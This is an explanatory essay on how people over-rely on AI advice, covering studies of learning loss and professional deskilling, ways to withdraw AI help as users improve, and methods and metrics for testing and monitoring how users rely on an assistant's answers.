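Good results during practice can hide a loss of learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 mathematics students at a Turkish high school. Some practised with only their notes and textbook, some also had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a tutoring version. Knowledge at Wharton describes the tutor as a chatbot with input from teachers that gave hints instead of answers. All then took a test without AI.

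KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students without AI, and students with the tutor solved 127 percent more. On the test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those without AI, so the tutor's safeguards removed the harm but did not produce extra learning.

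The hints may not fully explain the tutor's results. A simulation of the trial, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, notes that the tutor's instructions also contained the solution to each problem, which made it less likely to mislead students. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the real trial took place in autumn 2023. Models made many more mistakes in mathematics then, and current models would rarely get such problems wrong. That removes one possible cause of the harm, but a student who copies correct answers still gets no practice.

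People can also learn more with AI help than with no help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with 2 percent for those who received none. The effect on learning seems to depend on whether the help leaves the learner with something to do.

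### Lost skill in professional work

Experts could lose their skills through lack of practice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. In examinations done without the tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 percent in the three months after.

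The study covered 1,443 examinations, so the true fall could plausibly be from about 2 to 10 percentage points. It was also observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the fall. Even if the tool caused it, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less able, and the study can't show whether they would have recovered with practice.

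Buçinca and colleagues cite an accounting case in which people had relied for years on a system for managing fixed assets. The decline in their skills became apparent only once they no longer had the system. One case can't show how common such declines are. Neither example involved a chatbot or tested a different way of presenting the advice.

### Reducing help as the user improves

Teachers often give a beginner full support and withdraw it gradually. None of these experiments tested an AI that did so, but their results suggest how one might work. For a buyer who has said that she wants to learn, the assistant could move through four stages:

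1. It gives its estimate and explains how it differs from the guess most people would make.
2. It gives the relevant facts and leaves the final sum to her.
3. It asks for her estimate and then tells her which fact she has missed, if any.
4. It comments only when her estimate is more than about 15 percent from its own.

The user should move to the next stage when her unaided estimates are good, and go back a stage if they get worse. Her results with help are the wrong measure, because the Turkish students' practice scores rose while their learning suffered. Her own sense of how well she is doing is also unreliable, as Buçinca and colleagues found. Where possible, the assistant should compare her estimates with real bills, because comparing them only with its own figures would train her to copy its errors.

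A buyer who wants one figure by Friday should get it. Professionals such as the Polish doctors could take a similar approach by doing some cases without the AI and seeing its findings afterwards. That would keep them in practice and show when their skill was slipping, but the AI would have to review every case before the patient left, so that no patient lost the benefit of it.

It is much less clear how stated confidence affects learning. Neither Jones and colleagues nor the experiments on estimates, meals, exercise or mathematics varied it. Gajos and Mamykina call this an open question, and their results give reasons to expect an effect in either direction. People learned from an explanation when it came as definite feedback, but not when nearly the same explanation came with a recommendation from an AI that they knew could be wrong. Stated doubt might therefore make people less willing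 to learn from an answer, though the two conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether people found out if their own answer was right. Doubt could equally make people think harder, as leaving out the recommendation seems to have done.

Until someone tests this, a developer can use the assistant's confidence to choose the form of help. When the assistant is very likely to be right, the user can safely learn from a hint or a contrast with a common mistake. When it isn't, the assistant should say so and help the user find the answer elsewhere, because a hint towards a wrong answer could affect all the user's later estimates.

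## Testing a presentation before release

After choosing a hedge, a percentage or a list of sources, a developer still has to test how it affects users. Testing the model alone isn't enough. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases on their own. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than people who used their ordinary resources.

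### The procedure

A test that compares two presentations can follow these steps:

1. Choose questions that resemble the ones users ask and have known answers.
2. Include wrong advice about as often as the real advisor gives it.
3. Record each participant's own answer before the advice, or have a separate group answer without AI.
4. Assign participants to the presentations at random.
5. Let participants answer "I don't know", and include a few questions that nobody can answer.
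6. Measure separately how often participants follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.
7. Ask how confident they are in each final answer, and compare this with how often they are right.
8. Finish with similar questions that they answer without the advisor.

A trial run helps with the first step. Before their experiments, Jones and colleagues had 90 students answer the 30 questions alone. The students got 47 percent right on average, with individual questions ranging from 19 to 88 percent. You can't use a question that nobody can answer alone to test whether a presentation helps people catch errors, and people don't need the advisor for a question that everybody can answer.

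In the third step, asking people for an answer before they see the advice shows which of them already agreed with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that these cases reveal nothing about reliance. But asking for a first answer can also make people more careful, so if the product will show its advice at once, the developer should test it that way and compare the results with those of a group without AI.

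Testers can also use that group to check whether the advisor helps at all. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites an older finding that automated aids may leave people worse off than no aid when the aids are less than about 70 to 75 percent reliable.

If participants can't answer "I don't know", they have to guess when they are unsure, and the developer can't tell whether a presentation suppresses doubt. "I don't know" should count separately from right and wrong answers, except on questions that nobody can answer, where it is the right answer.

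### How often the advice should be wrong

People may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one study where a tenth of the images contained targets, they missed more than half of the targets. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures of an automated system when it was less reliable, though fewer than when they did the task manually.

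The evidence is mixed. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people rejected wrong advice about equally often whether or not the automation was highly reliable. A developer therefore can't assume that results from a test with frequent wrong advice will apply to a reliable assistant, or predict how far off they will be.

A test with a realistic error rate needs many participants. If the advisor is right 95 percent of the time, someone who answers 40 questions will see only two errors on average. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 85 to 75 percent, the test needs about 250 responses to wrong advice for each presentation, which means about 125 people per presentation. The real number is somewhat higher because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

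Some researchers save effort by building up the advisor's reputation before introducing errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. This is good evidence that experts can accept a trusted advisor's mistakes, but the suggestions were wrong too often to show how frequently experts would do so at work.

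### Measures of reliance

Raees and Papangelis found two main approaches to measuring reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed, each used in 10. The traditional approach uses only the advice and the final answer. It measures overreliance as a share of all wrong advice and underreliance as a share of all right advice.

The other approach also uses the first answer, to find out whether the advice changed anything. Schemmer and colleagues introduced its two measures in 2023:

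relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

The remaining two studies used a third approach, which sorts every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the technology's influence was helpful or harmful.

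Suppose a participant answers 100 yes-or-no questions. She gets 60 right alone, the advisor gets 80 right, and their errors are independent.

| First answer | Advice | Questions | Right after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |

Her RAIR is 24/32, or 75 percent, and her RSR is 3/12, or 25 percent. She rejected 8 of the advisor's 80 right answers, so her underreliance is 10 percent. Her overreliance is 17/20, or 85 percent. The advice misled her on nine of those 17 questions, and she had already made the same mistake as the advisor on the other eight.

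Researchers also use simpler measures, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for several. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the advice, here 89 percent. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which she adopted the advice, here 33 of 44, or 75 percent. Both measures include cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong, so a rise in either could be good or bad.

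Published formulas need checking before use. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures the same label, "RAIR", and the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the formula for weight of advice with the numerator and denominator swapped.

The same appendix defines overreliance as the share of all initial disagreements in which someone changes a right answer to a wrong one. In the example, that is 9/44, or about 20 percent. If the advisor improved to 95 percent accuracy and the participant gave up right answers just as readily, this figure would drop to about 5 percent, because nearly all the disagreements would come from her own mistakes. The developer might conclude that the participant had become better at resisting the advisor's errors when she had not changed.

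Even a combined score for appropriate reliance can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, so there is no sign that the explanations helped them catch errors.

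### Confidence and the unaided test

A developer can calculate calibration error and AUC for users' confidence just as for a model's. Reporting how sure users were when they followed wrong advice is also useful, because they are least likely to check those errors. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when a decision aid suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0 percent when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to be more confident with the aid than without it, but their confidence did not match the aid's accuracy.

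People can also keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on samples that were 60 percent dark. People who used the AI without a warning misclassified 35 percent of those samples, compared with 4 percent for people without AI. In a later phase without the AI, the unwarned group still misclassified 24 percent of such samples, compared with 15 percent for people who had been warned about AI errors and 6 percent for people who had never had the AI. Former AI users made few errors on the other samples, so an overall average would have made the harm look much smaller. A test of users without the advisor should therefore include the kinds of question that the advisor gets wrong.

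If the developer also wants to know whether the advisor teaches people anything, the test needs more groups. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, compared people who had AI during training, during the task, during both, or during neither. Accuracy was 67.8 percent with no AI, 75.5 percent with AI during the task only, and 81.3 percent with AI during both. Recall, the share of positive cases found, was somewhat higher for people who trained with the AI and then worked alone (74.7 percent) than for people who had it only during the task (70.6 percent).

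### Why trust ratings can't replace behaviour

How much people say they trust an assistant is a poor guide to what they do, though it is much easier to measure than hundreds of decisions. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more also followed it more, but trust accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated the advisor that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet it still persuaded 61 percent of them on the last question.

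Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reported little trust in AI, citing its invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested versions of an AI that differed in warmth and in how much they adapted to the user's context. With each version, 38 to 44 percent of participants changed their decision from approval to rejection. Trust in the AI's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted reliance, and the link was weak.

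Even with better questions, a high rating can't show whether people trust the right answers. Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found searching with a language model more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate. Ratings still help predict whether people will want to use a product.

### Comparing two presentations

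Suppose a test finds that users of presentation A follow 95 percent of right advice and 85 percent of wrong advice. Users of presentation B follow 88 and 50 percent. Assume that users who reject wrong advice find the right answer half the time, and that users who reject right advice are always wrong. If the advisor is right with probability p, users' accuracy is

accuracy = p × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong advice rejected) × 0.5

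If the advisor is right 80 percent of the time, A gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 77.5 percent. The table shows the results for other advisors.

| Advisor's accuracy (percent) | Users' accuracy with A (percent) | Users' accuracy with B (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60.0 | 62.8 |
| 71.4 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 80 | 77.5 | 75.4 |
| 95 | 90.6 | 84.9 |

The two presentations give the same average accuracy when the advisor is right about 71 percent of the time. Above that rate, a developer who looks only at average accuracy will choose A, even though users shown A accept 85 percent of the advisor's errors.

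Users' average accuracy is a weak measure of their judgment because it approaches the advisor's accuracy as they follow more of the advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7 percent of the time. Users who follow two thirds of its advice could be right anywhere from 33.3 to 100 percent of the time, depending on which answers they reject.

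*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from following advice too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. The same distinction can be roughly applied to A and B. With the 80 percent advisor, A's users follow 93 percent of all advice. If they followed the same share at random, they would be right 75.1 percent of the time, so their judgment adds only 2.4 points. B's users follow 80.4 percent of all advice and would be right 66.3 percent of the time at random, so their judgment adds 9.1 points. However, B's users reject too much advice overall. The developer might fix that by telling them the advisor's record, and then test the new version.

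As the advisor improves, A's lead in average accuracy grows. The choice between A and B then depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose following a wrong answer is k times as harmful as any other error. B is better if k is above 1.3 with an advisor that is 80 percent accurate, above 4.3 with one that is 95 percent accurate, and above about 20 with one that is 99 percent accurate.

If the house buyer wrongly doubts a sound boiler, she might waste £30 on an inspection. If she wrongly trusts a failing one, she might have to spend £3,000 replacing it. That makes k about 100, so B is better for her even with an advisor that is right 99 percent of the time. For a low-stakes question, such as how long to boil an egg, A is better. The same assistant could switch between them depending on the stakes.

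These calculations also assume that users' habits stay fixed while the advisor improves. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors become harder to detect as models become more capable, because their answers are more convincing. If so, B's users might accept far more than half of a better model's errors, and the developer would have to measure both rates again.

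### How tests mislead

If the advice in a test is always wrong, the presentation that makes people reject everything will score best. Such a test can show that people accept errors, but not whether those who reject them are judging each piece of advice or distrusting all of it. Jones and colleagues dropped their always-wrong advisor from the fourth experiment because they considered the other two advisors, one always right and one right half the time, more plausible.

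A developer should recruit people who face the real decision, and pay them partly for accuracy if the test has no consequences. Trivia questions without stakes give people little reason to check the AI's advice and little knowledge to check it with, whereas the house buyer knows her own bills and could lose thousands of pounds. In 45 percent of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the tasks were not relevant to the participants' expertise, and 7 of the 22 studies used a simulated AI.

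A single-session test can make a new presentation look more effective than it is, because users haven't yet learned to skip it. It also can't measure whether users lose skill over time. Repeating the test with the same people after several weeks of use would help with both problems.

Tests with small groups rank presentations unreliably. If two groups of 20 people are compared and each person sees four wrong answers, a difference in overreliance of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be chance. Trying many measures also makes false positives more likely. Raees and Papangelis's appendix lists ten behavioural measures. If these were independent, a developer who applied all ten to two equally good presentations would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. The developer should therefore choose the main measure before seeing the results.

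Most tests also treat advice as something people accept or reject whole. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's answer may be partly right, and that its influence can build up over several turns. For the heating estimate, a test could record which of the assistant's claims the buyer accepted, such as the floor area and the state of the loft, not just her final figure. For written work, the researchers suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the user's final version.

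Developers who replace human participants with language models may get misleading results. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared several open models with 50 people from an earlier study. Both the people and the models were given the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When the wording sounded sure, people relied on answers about college mathematics 90 percent of the time. One small model did so 5 percent of the time, another 95 percent, and a third never did. In a second test, the most accurate simulated users missed the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. They also predicted differences in reliance between subjects less accurately than a rule that assumed no difference.

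Larger or newer models might simulate users better, but sounding human is not enough. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared simulated and real users of coding agents and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46 percent of the time, close to chance. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users asked more questions and were more polite than real ones, and were especially poor stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated users can help a developer find broken instructions or confusing questions, but they can't yet show how much people will rely on an answer.

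### Monitoring after release

A released product has users with real stakes, but the developer no longer knows what they thought before they asked. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of chatbot conversations, using a language model to classify each user's next message. Among replies to claims or recommendations that users could have checked, 28.7 percent asked for support or disputed the answer. In the same exchanges, 31.9 percent of the chatbots' answers invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33 percent included a web address.

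The logs don't record whether users click on sources or search elsewhere, so a user who moves on without objecting may still have checked the answer carefully. Users who object may also be wrong. A rise in objections could mean that users have become more alert or that the answers have become worse.

A developer can learn more by grading a random sample of answers and comparing how users responded to the right and wrong ones. If users question 20 percent of the wrong answers and 19 percent of the right ones, their questions do little to catch errors. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a study by Liu and colleagues in which 77 people used a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. Participants who relied on the chatbot too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped reading the material first. Developers can easily record copying and source clicks, although copying is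 harmless when the answer is right.

In a live product, a developer can randomly assign different honest ways of presenting confidence to users who agree to take part, ask them later how their decisions turned out, and invite some of them to take a test without the AI's help every few months. Planting errors in the product would be wrong, because users may act on them.
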